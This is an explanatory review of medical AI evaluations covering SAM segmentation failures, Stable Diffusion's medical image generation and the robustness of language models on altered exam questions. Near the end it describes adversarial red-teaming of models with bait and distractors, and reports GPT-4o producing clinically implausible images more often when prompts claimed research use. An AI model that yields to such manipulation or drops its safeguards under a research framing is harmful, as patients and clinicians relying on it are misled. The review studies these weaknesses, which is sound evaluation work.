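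On real and realistic images, the correlation between separability and IoU averaged 0.65, ranging from 0.82 on MOSE to 0.32 for deer filmed by wildlife cameras, often in poor light. On iShape, it averaged about 0.68 for the SAM family and 0.33 for the network trained on that dataset. For the deer, a network trained on the same kind of footage showed almost no correlation (−0.07). The evidence that SAM is unusually sensitive is therefore clearer for low contrast than for branching shapes.

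None of these images were medical scans, but Huang and colleagues' correlations for brightness and outline complexity in medical images agree with these results. Together, the two studies make a good case.

### Intensity windowing

Low contrast on a CT scan can also result from a poor conversion. CT scanners record density in Hounsfield units, a scale on which water is 0 and air is about −1,000. SAM takes ordinary pictures with 256 levels of brightness per colour, so software has to convert the scan first.

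Suppose a scan covers a range of 4,000 units, and a lesion differs from the tissue around it by 20 units. If the software compresses the full range into 256 levels, each level covers 4,000/256 ≈ 15.6 units, and the lesion is only about one level brighter or darker than its surroundings, which is too small a difference to see on a screen.

Radiologists avoid this by choosing a window, a limited range of densities to display. *RA V-Net* (2021) explains that everything below the window appears black and everything above it white. With a window of 400 units, each of the 256 gray levels covers 400/256 = 1.6 units, and the same lesion differs from its surroundings by about 13 levels.

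López Escoriza and Amargant Alvarez found that an intensity window chosen for bone improved SAM 2's accuracy by 30% over raw CT data. In their larger test, preparing the scans raised Dice from 0.594 to 0.804, but this preparation also included cropping them to the relevant region.

Huang and colleagues stretched each scan's full range of values over the 256 levels instead of using a window, and they mention that CT values can run from −2,000 to 2,000. This may have lowered their CT scores. With one click, SAM's Dice score for the liver was 70% on CT and 87% on MRI, and for the spleen it was 73% and 83%. There was hardly any difference for the kidney or stomach, however, and the CT and MRI scans came from different patients, so the lack of a window is only one possible reason.

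The window has to suit the target, and a narrow one isn't always better. *Fully-automated Body Composition Analysis in Routine CT Imaging Using 3D Semantic Segmentation* (2020) trained networks directly on CT scans and got its lowest Dice score, 0.829 in cross-validation, with a window from −150 to 250 units. Wider windows worked better, and supplying several at once raised the score above 0.95. The targets included bone and the chest cavity, which contain many values outside the narrow window. A poor SAM score on CT is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper gives the conversion from CT units to pixel values.

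### Depth lost between slices

A blood vessel running through a stack of slices appears on each one as a small disc, which may look just like a nodule. A radiologist tells them apart by scrolling through the slices. The original SAM can't do this because it processes each slice separately. *MorVess* (2026), a paper on outlining lung vessels, argues that even fine-tuned versions of SAM don't represent the vessels' three-dimensional structure if they work slice by slice.

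SAM 2's video memory recovers some of this information. But objects in a video usually change gradually, while anatomy can change abruptly from one slice to the next, as López Escoriza and Amargant Alvarez point out. They limited SAM 2's memory to the two most recent slices and nearby prompts, which raised Dice from 0.804 to 0.841 without any training. Vertebrae, whose shape changes especially sharply between slices, gained 12.5 points, but the effect on most bones was modest.

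Processing scans in three dimensions does not guarantee a better result either. *RadioActive* (Ulrich, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compared general and medical models on whole scans, with prompts on only a few slices. SAM 2 outperformed all the medical models, including SAM-Med 3D and SegVol, which process the scan as a volume. Loss of depth handicaps SAM, but in that test it mattered less than the other differences between the models.

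### Clicks inside nested structures

Mazurowski and colleagues noticed that SAM's highest-confidence mask for a click usually covers a connected area of similar brightness around it. A click on the dead core of a brain tumour would therefore tend to select only the core. If the user wanted the whole tumour and the core makes up 20% of it, even a perfect outline of the core would have a Dice score of only 0.33.

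In Huang and colleagues' results for one type of MRI, clearer prompts improved SAM's score for brain tumours. With one click, SAM scored 98% for the whole brain but only 40% for tumours. Five clicks inside the tumour raised the tumour score to 47%, five more outside it raised it to 55%, and a box raised it to 72%. Ambiguity therefore seems to explain much of the failure with clicks. It can't explain all of it, because a tight box leaves little doubt about which object the user means, and SAM still scored only 72% with one.

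Many papers test only one round of prompts. Ulrich and colleagues criticize this because a doctor could often resolve the ambiguity with a second click. They think a low one-click score may be a poor measure of how useful a model is in practice.

### Small targets

Studies disagree on how strongly target size is related to accuracy. Mazurowski and colleagues found only a small correlation that was not statistically significant, while Huang and colleagues found a moderate one with boxes (0.43) and a weaker one with clicks (0.29). Mazurowski and colleagues used the average target size of each dataset, which hides differences between large and small targets within a dataset. Huang and colleagues used individual structures, and far more of them, so their result deserves more weight.

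Part of the correlation comes from how the score is calculated, since one wrong pixel lowers the score for a small target much more than for a large one. Small targets may also be difficult for any model. *SAMRI-3D* (2026) adapted SAM 2 to MRI volumes. Its model and all those it was compared with did poorly on a scattered brain tumour and a thin piece of cartilage.

### Were medical images simply missing from training?

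A common explanation for all these failures is that SAM learned from photographs, not scans. This explains failures with text prompts well, because a model can't connect "polyp" with an endoscopy image unless its training linked the two. SAM 3 also mislabels objects in non-medical images. In *TAG*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested it on everyday, urban and aerial scenes. When they kept its outlines but corrected the categories, its average IoU on one dataset rose by 47.2 points, because it had outlined many objects well but put them in the wrong category. Adding medical images to the training data wouldn't necessarily fix this, since SAM 3 also did poorly with text prompts on datasets that Liu and colleagues think it may have trained on.

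The target's shape and contrast explain much more about SAM's results with clicks and boxes than the lack of medical images in its training data does. If that lack were the main cause of failure, SAM should do badly on nearly all scans. SAM's makers did not specifically train it on CT scans, yet in Huang and colleagues' tests it scored 92% for the upper arm bone on CT with one click and only 64% for the muscular wall of the left ventricle on CT with a box. Shape and contrast account for this gap and also for SAM's failures on photographs of fences and branches, which a lack of medical images would not predict.

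A narrower version of the explanation is more convincing. Zhang and colleagues suspect that SAM's training photographs contained few dense trees and few objects that blend into their background. This would explain why SAM loses so much accuracy on such objects, and it is consistent with the better results of networks trained on them. A direct test would be to train SAM's encoder on many photographs of such objects, but no medical images, and then try it on retinal vessels.

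## Can Stable Diffusion produce a correct medical image?

The 2022 versions of Stable Diffusion that most medical studies tested can't produce a correct medical image without further training. Their chest X-rays look only loosely like real ones, and their prostate MRI scans don't look like prostate MRI at all. After training on tens of thousands of real chest X-rays, the model produces convincing ones. On average, these show the main finding in the prompt but not all the other findings.

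### The three parts of Stable Diffusion

The first part of Stable Diffusion is an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an image into a much smaller grid of numbers, and its decoder turns such a grid back into an image. The second part is a text encoder, which converts the prompt into numbers. It comes from CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures to captions from the internet. The third part is a U-Net, a network that removes noise from the compressed grid.

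During training, software compresses a real image and adds random noise N to the grid. The U-Net receives the noisy grid and the encoded caption, and predicts the noise. The training then reduces the average squared error of this prediction N̂ over the h × w positions in the grid:

Loss = (1 / hw) Σ (N̂ − N)²

To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise. The U-Net removes a little of it at a time, guided by the prompt, and the decoder converts the result into a picture.

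Each part of Stable Diffusion could cause an incorrect medical image. The autoencoder might lose a small lesion during compression, the text encoder might represent two diseases too similarly, or the U-Net might never have learned what either disease looks like.

### Which part fails on chest X-rays

Chambon, Bluethgen and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting Pretrained Vision-Language Foundational Models to Medical Imaging Domains*, tested Stable Diffusion's components separately, starting with the autoencoder. They passed real chest X-rays through it unmodified, and a radiologist rated 100 of the reconstructions. The average rating was 4.5 out of 5, and none was below 3. Printed annotations became unreadable and some wires blurred, but the reconstructions mostly preserved the medical findings. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), a separate classifier had an AUC of 0.877 on the original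 images and 0.881 on the reconstructions. Lung lesions were the main exception. Their AUC fell from 0.766 to 0.728, so the autoencoder may lose some fine detail.

The researchers tested the text encoder by encoding the conclusions of radiology reports and checking what percentage of the ten most similar reports shared the same finding. CLIP's encoder scored 52.9% and beat four of six encoders trained on medical text. The best medical encoder scored 61.1%. The gap was wider for some findings, such as pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), where CLIP's encoder scored 72.0% and the best medical encoder scored 92.8%.

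The researchers then replaced CLIP's encoder with the best medical one and added a small network to convert its output into CLIP's format. The images got worse and no longer looked like X-rays. The U-Net had learned to work with CLIP's output, and the conversion was evidently too poor for it to use.

Retraining the U-Net worked much better. The researchers used only ten X-rays, five normal and five with a pleural effusion. They also mixed in images the model had generated, a technique called prior preservation, which helps a model keep what it has already learned. They then generated 100 images, half of them with a prompt for an effusion. The classifier separated the two halves with an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the original Stable Diffusion.

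That 0.98 is higher than the classifier's AUC on real effusions, which suggests that the generated effusions were unusually obvious. The researchers also concede that the images lacked variety. Their experiment shows that the U-Net can learn to draw a finding, but it can't learn from five examples how that finding varies between patients.

### Why a realistic image can be medically wrong

If a prompt asks for a collapsed lung and the model draws a healthy one, the image is wrong even if it looks realistic. Many findings are small. A partly collapsed lung may show up only as a fine line, and the training loss gives that line no extra weight. If a finding covers 1% of the grid, the U-Net can get it wrong and still have a low average error.

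The usual score for generated images, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), can miss these errors. To compute it, software runs a set of real images and a set of generated ones through a neural network and records the features. It then compares the two sets' average features (μ) and how the features vary together (the covariance matrix Σ):

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID means the two sets are more alike. FID depends on the network and the number of images, so values from different papers are rarely comparable.

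The standard network for FID learned its features from photographs of everyday objects, and those features may barely respond to a faint line on an X-ray. FID also compares whole sets of images, not each image with its prompt. If a model drew perfect X-rays but swapped the healthy and diseased ones, the full set would still have an excellent FID, even though every image would show the opposite of what its prompt requested.

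Chambon and colleagues' results show how misleading FID can be. The AUC in the last column measures how well the classifier could tell images with a requested effusion from those without.

| Version of Stable Diffusion | FID, plain X-ray prompt | FID, effusion prompt | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.097 | 0.151 | 0.51 |
| Medical text encoder, translated per document | 0.266 | 0.104 | 0.14 |
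| Retrained U-Net, no prior preservation | 0.034 | 0.041 | 0.46 |
| Retrained U-Net, with prior preservation | 0.170 | 0.086 | 0.98 |

The version with the best FID did not draw recognizable effusions on request. Only one version did so reliably, and its FID on the plain prompt was worse than the original model's, so anyone choosing a model by FID alone would have rejected it.

### RoentGen

The same Stanford group then trained Stable Diffusion on far more data, 38,009 frontal chest X-rays from one Boston hospital, each with the radiologist's written conclusion (Chambon, Bluethgen and colleagues, 2022, *RoentGen*). They left the autoencoder unchanged and trained the U-Net and text encoder together for 60,000 steps, which took about a day.

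This time they also computed FID with features from a network trained on chest X-rays. The original model scored 47.7, a version fine-tuned on a few images scored 19.5, and RoentGen scored 3.6. Training only the U-Net gave 9.2, so training the text encoder as well helped. When the researchers trained the U-Net from scratch along with the text encoder, the FID was 4.9, so with this many X-rays, the U-Net's earlier training on photographs gave only a modest advantage.

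The medical text encoders also did better than before. With a U-Net trained from scratch and a frozen text encoder, the FID was 16.5 for CLIP's encoder but 6.0 and 6.7 for two medical ones. The earlier swap probably failed because the U-Net had not been trained to use the new encoder's output, rather than because medical encoders are unsuitable.

Two radiologists with seven and nine years' experience first compared 104 pairs of real and generated X-rays on a scale from −2 (the generated image is more realistic) to 2 (the real one is much more realistic). Their average ratings were 1.67 and 1.81, so they could usually tell the real image from the generated one. Many generated images were recognizable by their electrodes and other devices, which had breaks or streaks that real devices don't have. The unchanged autoencoder may have contributed to these flaws, since it had blurred wires and device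 parts in the earlier tests.

The radiologists then rated how well 107 generated images matched their prompts. A score of −2 meant no match, 0 meant that the image showed the most important finding but not everything else, and 2 meant a perfect match. The averages were 0.41 and 0.29, with standard deviations of about 1.4, so some images must have matched well while others missed even the main finding.

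A classifier gave a more favourable result. Averaged over five findings, its AUC was 0.81 on RoentGen's images and about 0.82 on real ones. (The paper gives 0.67 for the real images, but this doesn't match the five separate figures in its table.) Images from some versions trained for only 1,000 steps scored as high as 0.84, although the researchers judged them worse by eye. They suspect these versions exaggerated every abnormality, which made the images easier to classify.

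The generated images were also useful as training data. New classifiers trained on 30,000 real X-rays reached an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.80 for those trained on 30,000 generated ones and 0.84 for those trained on both. But this was an in-distribution test, so the benefit may not extend to other hospitals.

### Prostate MRI, tissue slides and ultrasound

How badly the original model fails depends on the type of scan. Chambon and colleagues prompted it with "a photo of a lung xray" and got black-and-white images of a chest. In *Medical diffusion on a budget*, de Wilde, Saha and colleagues (2024) prompted a newer version, Stable Diffusion 2.0, for a prostate MRI scan and got images that vaguely resembled medical scans but were nothing like a prostate MRI. Chest X-rays are much more common than prostate scans, so the model's training data probably contained more of them.

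Without fine-tuning, Stable Diffusion may produce poor chest X-rays. In *Exploring Foundation Models for Synthetic Medical Imaging*, da Silva, Bernardes and colleagues (2024) showed a doctor chest X-rays from Stable Diffusion 1.5, some of which looked like colourful cartoons. The doctor gave them the lowest realism score, 1 out of 5. The best of five versions fine-tuned on 30 X-rays scored 5 for healthy chests and 3 for chests with tuberculosis, but three of the five still scored 1 on both, so the training settings mattered a great deal. Only one doctor rated the images, so the exact scores are not very reliable.

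De Wilde and colleagues adapted the model to prostate MRI with textual inversion, which leaves all three parts unchanged and trains only the numbers that stand for a new "word" in the prompt. They used 100 training images for each class, healthy and cancerous. A classifier trained only on the generated images detected cancer on real scans with an AUC of 0.766, close to the 0.780 of a classifier trained on 200 real scans. With ten training images per class instead of 100, the AUC was only 0.562.

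They also compared their images with those of StyleGAN3, an older type of image generator. StyleGAN3 had a better FID, 53 against 99, and its FID was also better when they used features from a network trained on medical images. Yet a prostate radiologist who didn't know which model had made each image preferred Stable Diffusion in 36 of 50 pairs. StyleGAN3 had produced more images with incorrect anatomy. One radiologist's preference isn't decisive, but it suggests that using medical features isn't enough to make FID a good test of anatomy.

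In *Expanding Small-Scale Datasets with Guided Imagination*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of fine-tuning on three other modalities. They used Stable Diffusion to enlarge three small datasets fivefold with variations of real medical images, then trained a classifier on each. The table gives each classifier's accuracy.

| Training images | Colon tissue | Breast ultrasound | Abdominal CT | Average |
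|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 72.4% | 55.8% | 76.3% | 68.2% |
| With images from untuned Stable Diffusion | 80.8% | 59.4% | 79.5% | 73.2% |
| With images from fine-tuned Stable Diffusion | 86.9% | 77.4% | 80.7% | 81.7% |

Untuned Stable Diffusion raised the average by 5 points without always producing correct medical images. Each variation started from a real scan or slide, but the variations of colon tissue looked more like sketches and lacked the diseased areas. RandAugment, which only applies standard changes such as rotation and altered contrast to the real images, gave a higher average of 75.8%. Fine-tuning made the most difference for breast ultrasound (18 points) and very little for abdominal CT (about 1 point).

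### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and the missing diseases

In *Pixels Under Pressure*, TehraniNasab, Kumar and Arbel (2025) compared ways of fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on chest X-rays. They generated up to 5,000 images per condition and used a classifier to check whether each showed what its prompt described. The table includes LoRA, full training of the U-Net, and BitFit, which trains only the constants (bias terms) that each layer adds to its output.

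| Method | FID | Healthy | Enlarged heart | Fluid in the lungs | Pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full U-Net training | 3.42 | 91.6% | 24.1% | 25.7% | 15.7% |
| LoRA | 5.65 | 98.9% | 5.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| BitFit | 5.05 | 86.4% | 4.8% | 9.8% | 13.4% |

Full training did best of the three for every disease shown, but the classifier still recognized the requested disease in at most about a quarter of its images. With LoRA, the classifier hardly ever recognized it, although the researchers found the images visually competitive. These FIDs were computed with a network trained on chest X-rays, but even with medical features, FID doesn't measure whether an image matches its prompt. Some of the misses may be classifier errors, since the paper doesn't report how often the classifier recognizes these diseases in real X-rays.

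TehraniNasab and colleagues also trained classifiers on generated images alone and tested them on real ones. Three of the six fine-tuning methods had an accuracy of exactly 90.9% for "no finding", three had 89.4% for pneumothorax, and three had 67.8% for fluid in the lungs. These classifiers probably gave the same answer for every patient. The paper doesn't give the total number of test images, but if it was about 28,600, always answering "no" would produce all three figures. Even the high accuracies are therefore poor evidence that the classifiers learned anything about disease from the generated X-rays.

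*Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays* (2025), in which experts judged the images, also found a trade-off between looking realistic and showing the requested abnormality.

### Newer image generators

Some of these results no longer hold for newer general models. OpenAI added a new image generator to GPT-4o in March 2025, and a few months later Taloni, Taloni and colleagues (2025), in *AI deepfake*, reported that it could produce near-authentic images of the back of the eye. A general model can therefore sometimes produce a realistic medical image without medical fine-tuning. But these images are colour photographs, which are much closer to ordinary pictures than MRI scans are, so the result may not apply to other types of medical image.

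Newer models can also produce images that make no medical sense. *Trustworthy Medical Imaging with Large Language Models* (2025) gave GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 50 prompts for clinically implausible images. GPT-4o produced an image for 66% of them, and for 94% when the prompt added that the image was for research. Gemini produced images less often. Users therefore can't rely on these models to reject a medically mistaken prompt. The prompts tested safeguards rather than accuracy, and a model that draws impossible anatomy on request may still draw normal anatomy well.

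The newer models are easier to use because a doctor can describe a lesion in plain language without training a generator. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* suggests writing prompts from real radiology reports, which may reflect clinical language better than generic descriptions. It is less clear whether the resulting images are accurate enough to train a diagnostic model for real patients. *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026), a study of Google's Nano Banana, points out that most earlier work on that question used specialized generators or medical datasets.

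## Do language models still pass medical exams when the questions are altered?

Language models usually still pass after one small change to the questions, but with lower scores. Swapping generic drug names for brand names lowered the accuracy of 2024 models by about 4%. Replacing the correct answer with "None of the other answers" lowered the scores of six models by 9 to 38 percentage points, and three of them fell below 60%, the usual pass mark. When an automated attacker could keep altering a question until the model got it wrong, even the most robust model failed on most of the questions it had first answered correctly.

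### The exams and the current scores

The best-known benchmark is MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. It exists in English and Chinese, and the English test set has 1,273 questions from the US exam. Most describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis or the next step. An invented example in the same style:

*A 24-year-old woman has had burning on urination for two days. She is not pregnant, has no allergies and has a temperature of 36.8 °C. Which drug is most appropriate: nitrofurantoin, metformin, amlodipine or levothyroxine?*

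The answer is nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic for bladder infections. The other drugs treat diabetes, high blood pressure and an underactive thyroid.

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, ran 14 models on MedQA and three similar benchmarks in September 2026.

| Benchmark | What it asks | Lowest and highest score | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Patient cases from the US licensing exam | 67.5–94.7% | 87% |
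| MedMCQA | Single facts from Indian entrance exams | 58.4–83.8% | 90% |
| PubMedQA | Whether a study's abstract supports a claim | 74.8–81.6% | 78% |
| MedBullets | Patient cases for US exam preparation | 57.4–89.1% | No published figure |

All 14 models passed MedQA, and Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna shared the top score. GPT-4 scored 86.1% on it in 2023. The leading models now score almost the same on MedQA. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash were within three points of each other on a set of 1,273 questions. Scores are just as high on some other national exams. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* found that four leading models of 2025 answered 95.6–97.2% of Japanese licensing questions correctly.

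The same model can get quite different scores from different testers. Nananukul and Kejriwal report 85.6% on MedQA for the smallest MedGemma model, while its developers report 64.1% in *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*.

### "None of the other answers"

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". In the example above, this would replace nitrofurantoin. A clinician checked the altered questions and kept the 68 for which the new option was correct. The researchers then gave six models both versions of each question and prompted them to write out their reasoning before answering.

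DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which their developers had trained to reason at length, lost the least accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8% and o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%. Llama-3.3-70B lost the most, falling from 80.9% to 42.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o had losses of 26.5, 33.8 and 36.8 percentage points, but the paper's text and table disagree on which loss belongs to which model. These are all older models now. The estimates are rough because each question changes a model's accuracy by 1.5 points. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's loss runs from 2.7 to 18.9 points.

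The original and altered questions set different tasks, although Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both because the medicine is the same. A model only has to judge nitrofurantoin better than three other drugs to pick it, but to pick "None of the other answers" it has to be confident that every remaining drug is wrong. Doctors might find that harder too, but the study can't show whether their accuracy would also drop, because its clinician checked the questions and didn't sit them as an exam.

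However, the greater difficulty of the altered questions can't explain why some models lost more accuracy than others. DeepSeek-R1 and one of the three models in the middle group both scored 92.6% on the original questions, but DeepSeek-R1 lost 8.8 points on the altered ones and the other model lost 33.8.

The 32 questions that the clinician discarded point to a risk in larger studies that replace answers automatically. Suppose the example had offered trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, another antibiotic for bladder infections, instead of metformin. Removing nitrofurantoin would leave an acceptable answer on the list, so "None of the other answers" would be wrong. If 32% of a study's questions had this flaw, a perfect doctor would score only 68%.

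### An attacker with six alterations and five attempts

The Dynamic, Automatic and Systematic (DAS) red-teaming audit tested 16 models from 2024 and 2025 by deliberately trying to make them fail. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes how the researchers first changed only the instructions, telling the models that more than one option could be correct. This lowered the median MedQA score from 86% to 80%. Four models still scored above 90%, but the scores of Llama-4-Scout, MedGemma and Gemma-3 fell by more than 35%.

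The researchers then took 100 questions that each model had answered correctly and used another language model, the attacker, to alter them in six ways. The table shows each alteration applied to the bladder infection example.

| Alteration | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer negation | "None of the options are correct" replaces nitrofurantoin | The new option |
| Question inversion | "Which drugs are *not* appropriate?" | Metformin, amlodipine and levothyroxine |
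| Choice expansion | Four more drugs join the list, including azithromycin | Nitrofurantoin |
| Narrative distraction | "Her neighbour's dog has diabetes." | Nitrofurantoin |
| Cognitive bait | "A similar patient last week turned out to need metformin." | Nitrofurantoin |
| Physiological impossibility | Her temperature is 63 °C, and a new option says the text contains impossible information | The new option |

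The attacker had up to five rounds per question. It could combine alterations and adapt to the model's previous answers, and it stopped as soon as the model gave a wrong answer. On average, the models failed on 94% of the questions. Proprietary models failed on an average of 86.7%, and open ones on 98%. The most robust model, o4-mini, failed on 69%.

This doesn't mean the models would score 6% on an altered exam. Because the audit starts with correct answers, any changed answer counts as a loss. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a harmless rewording makes it lose eight of those but gain eight others. Its accuracy is still 80%, but the failure rate in an audit of the 80 correct answers would be 10%. Bedi and colleagues avoided this problem by testing all 68 questions, including those a model had first got wrong.

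Repeated attempts also raise the failure rate. If a model had a 43% chance of failing in each round, and the rounds were independent, it would fail on 94% of the questions within five rounds:

1 − 0.57⁵ = 0.94

The real rounds weren't independent, since the attacker learned from earlier ones. Nearly all the models failed within three rounds, so their failure rate per round was probably higher than 43%.

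Some altered questions were also flawed. Two physicians checked samples and judged 96% of the inverted questions, 97% of those with impossible values and 86% of those with extra options to be valid. They didn't answer the questions themselves. The researchers treat answer negation as practically 100% valid because it follows a fixed rule. But Bedi's clinician discarded 32 out of 100 similar questions, which is hard to reconcile with that assumption.

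Question inversion is the most convincing of the six alterations. It caused failures 60% of the time on average, and only 4% of the inverted questions were invalid, far too few to explain that rate. However, the scoring was strict, so a model that named only two of the three unsuitable drugs in the example would fail.

The researchers repeated the audit on HealthBench, a set of open-ended health questions with physician-written criteria for judging the answers. They used 192 cases, on which the best model, o3, scored 42% before any alteration. For each of the six best models, the attacker picked a criterion the model's answer had met and rewrote the question once to try to make the model violate it. For example, a user with chest pain might add that a friend's identical pain was only heartburn, and the model failed if it no longer recommended emergency care. The average failure rate was 76%.

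This test is closer to ordinary use because it doesn't depend on multiple-choice tricks or repeated attempts. But it includes only criteria the model had already met, and a model's free-text answer can change whenever the question does. Rewording the same questions without trying to mislead the models would show how many criteria they stop meeting anyway.

### Brand names, typos and missing words

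Patients often know a drug by its brand name, while exams mostly use the generic one. *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes RABBITS, a test made by replacing generic names with brand names in 378 MedQA and 348 MedMCQA questions. In the bladder infection example, nitrofurantoin would become Macrobid. Two physicians removed questions that the change had made inaccurate or ambiguous.

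Accuracy fell by 4% on average (range 1–10%). Llama-3-70B's accuracy, for example, fell from 76.6% to 69.7%. When asked directly, the larger models matched more than 97% of the brand names to their generic equivalents, so most of them had the knowledge they needed but didn't always apply it. *When helpfulness backfires* used the same drug pairs and similarly found that models complied with illogical requests even when they had the knowledge to recognize the mistake.

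Swapping drug names is a fairer test than using "None of the other answers" because the correct option keeps its meaning. The model does have to connect the brand name with the drug, but a pharmacist would hardly notice this small extra step.

Spelling mistakes and missing words do less damage than one might expect. Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, a biomedical model. The tasks were classifying tweets by sentiment, classifying medical abstracts by disease and answering questions about medical notes. These aren't exam questions, but the alterations would work on one:

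| Alteration | Low, medium and high levels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | 10%, 30% and 50% of characters | "burnign on urinatoin" |
| Homophones (words that sound alike) | 10%, 20% and 30% of words | "for two daze" |
| Missing words | 10%, 30% and 50% of words | "has had on urination for two days" |

In 151 of 270 comparisons, performance improved or fell by less than 5%. It fell by 5–50% in 104 comparisons and by more than half in the other 15, of which 12 involved the GPT model. Missing words were the most harmful alteration, which is unsurprising because the model can lose information it needs.

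The 270 comparisons are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they cover only 72 combinations of model, task, alteration and level. The researchers counted several measures of the same output separately. The results still help balance the DAS audit, because random mistakes are much less harmful than changes an attacker has chosen to cause errors.

The tone of a prompt can also affect a model's output. Harada (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models*, gave three small models six invented emergency cases in prompts that varied in features such as politeness and urgency. By the last stage of each case, the model's preferred action differed from its choice under the neutral prompt in 25–58% of comparisons, depending on the model and setup. The study didn't check which action was correct. The models ran with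 a little randomness, so some choices might have changed even with identical prompts.

### Memory or pattern matching?

Test contamination means that exam questions were in a model's training data, so the model may reproduce a memorized answer instead of working it out. Pattern matching is a different problem, in which a model chooses the answer that usually goes with certain words. This can happen even when the question was not in the training data.

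Contamination is very likely for MedQA because its questions are public. Gallifant and colleagues searched Dolma, a large public training dataset, for eight-token sequences from the questions (a token is a word or part of a word). They report contamination of 99% for the MedQA test set and 34% for MedMCQA. But a match this short doesn't prove that the whole question and its answer were in Dolma, because an opening such as "A 45-year-old man comes to the physician because of" could appear in many different questions.

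The researchers suggest that memorization may explain why models lose accuracy when drug names are changed. But accuracy fell less on MedQA, the more contaminated benchmark, which doesn't fit a simple version of this idea. Perhaps the models recognized the MedQA questions despite the new names. OLMo-1.7-7B, trained only on Dolma, scored just 31% on MedQA, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This small model evidently didn't learn the answers from having the questions in its training data.

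Nananukul and Kejriwal tested memory more directly by showing each of twelve models only the answer options and asking it to reconstruct the question. Given only the four drugs from the example, a model would be unlikely to come up with a 24-year-old woman with a bladder infection unless it had seen the question before. Qwen 3.7 Plus reconstructed the most questions, 26.8%, and the worst model reconstructed 9.3%.

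On average, the models' multiple-choice accuracy was 7.4 points higher on the questions they could reconstruct. If that difference applied to Qwen 3.7 Plus, its overall score would be only about 2 points (0.268 × 7.4) higher than its score on the other questions. Memory therefore seems to explain little of the high scores. The test isn't conclusive, because a model may have seen a question without being able to reconstruct it, or may reconstruct one it hasn't seen by inferring it from distinctive answer options.

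A cleaner test would compare old exam questions with new ones written after the model's training had ended, and then alter the new ones. Each explanation predicts a different set of scores:

| The model relies on | Old questions | New questions | Altered new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of the exam | High | Low | Low |
| Familiar patterns | High | High | Low |
| Medical understanding | High | High | High |

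Even then, an alteration that makes the questions harder could lower the score of a model with good medical understanding, so doctors would have to answer the same altered questions. MedBullets isn't new enough for this purpose, because its questions have appeared online since April 2022 and the models could reconstruct them about as often as the other questions. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) offers a benchmark that researchers can regenerate as needed, which is a possible source of new questions.

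There is good evidence that language models use pattern matching on drug names. Many generic names have an ending that indicates the type of drug, such as "-pril" for a group of blood pressure drugs. *What's in a Name?* (2026) gave models made-up names with real endings, as if there were a drug called "fendrapril". The models can't have memorized facts about these drugs, yet they often treated them as real drugs of the matching type, and did so more often than with nonsense words that had no such ending.

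The research institute Ai2 found the same pattern in its own model, Olmo 3. *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) reports that the model showed little knowledge of the specific drug for 51–59% of the drugs tested, and that its answers for another 12–18% seemed to depend on the name's ending. Relying on endings could explain part of the RABBITS result without any contamination, because replacing enalapril with its brand name, Vasotec, removes the ending that indicates its class.

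### Do newer models lose less?

Tests published in 2026 still find large drops in accuracy, and it isn't clear that the drops have shrunk. In *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026), replacing the correct answer lowered accuracy for 21 of 23 model configurations. The best model overall, D3-27B, fell from 82.5% to 67.0%, and Gemma4-31B-IT lost 16.4 points. These two losses are smaller than those of the four weakest models in Bedi's study, about the same as o3-mini's and larger than DeepSeek-R1's, but the two studies used different questions. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) also found substantial drops when no listed answer was correct, except for one model on the Polish version.

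Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, replaced the correct answers with "None of the Above" and found that all 17 models they tested did worse. On difficult published patient cases, GPT-4o correctly chose the new option about 30% of the time and the newer GPT-5.2 about 50%, where random guessing would give 25%. These figures may understate what the models can do, because the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. Some of the altered questions may also have had another acceptable answer.

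The wording of the new option also mattered. When it was "I don't know", GPT-5.2 chose it only 25% of the time. "I don't know" would be an odd answer from a model that had correctly ruled out every other option, so the low rate may not show the lack of humility that Guo and colleagues see in it.

Current models also lose a lot of accuracy when the answer options are removed. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that the average accuracy of twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model lost at least 24 points. Lucky guesses would account for only about 6 points of the average drop, because a model that knew 76.4% of the answers and guessed the rest at random among four options would score 82.3%.

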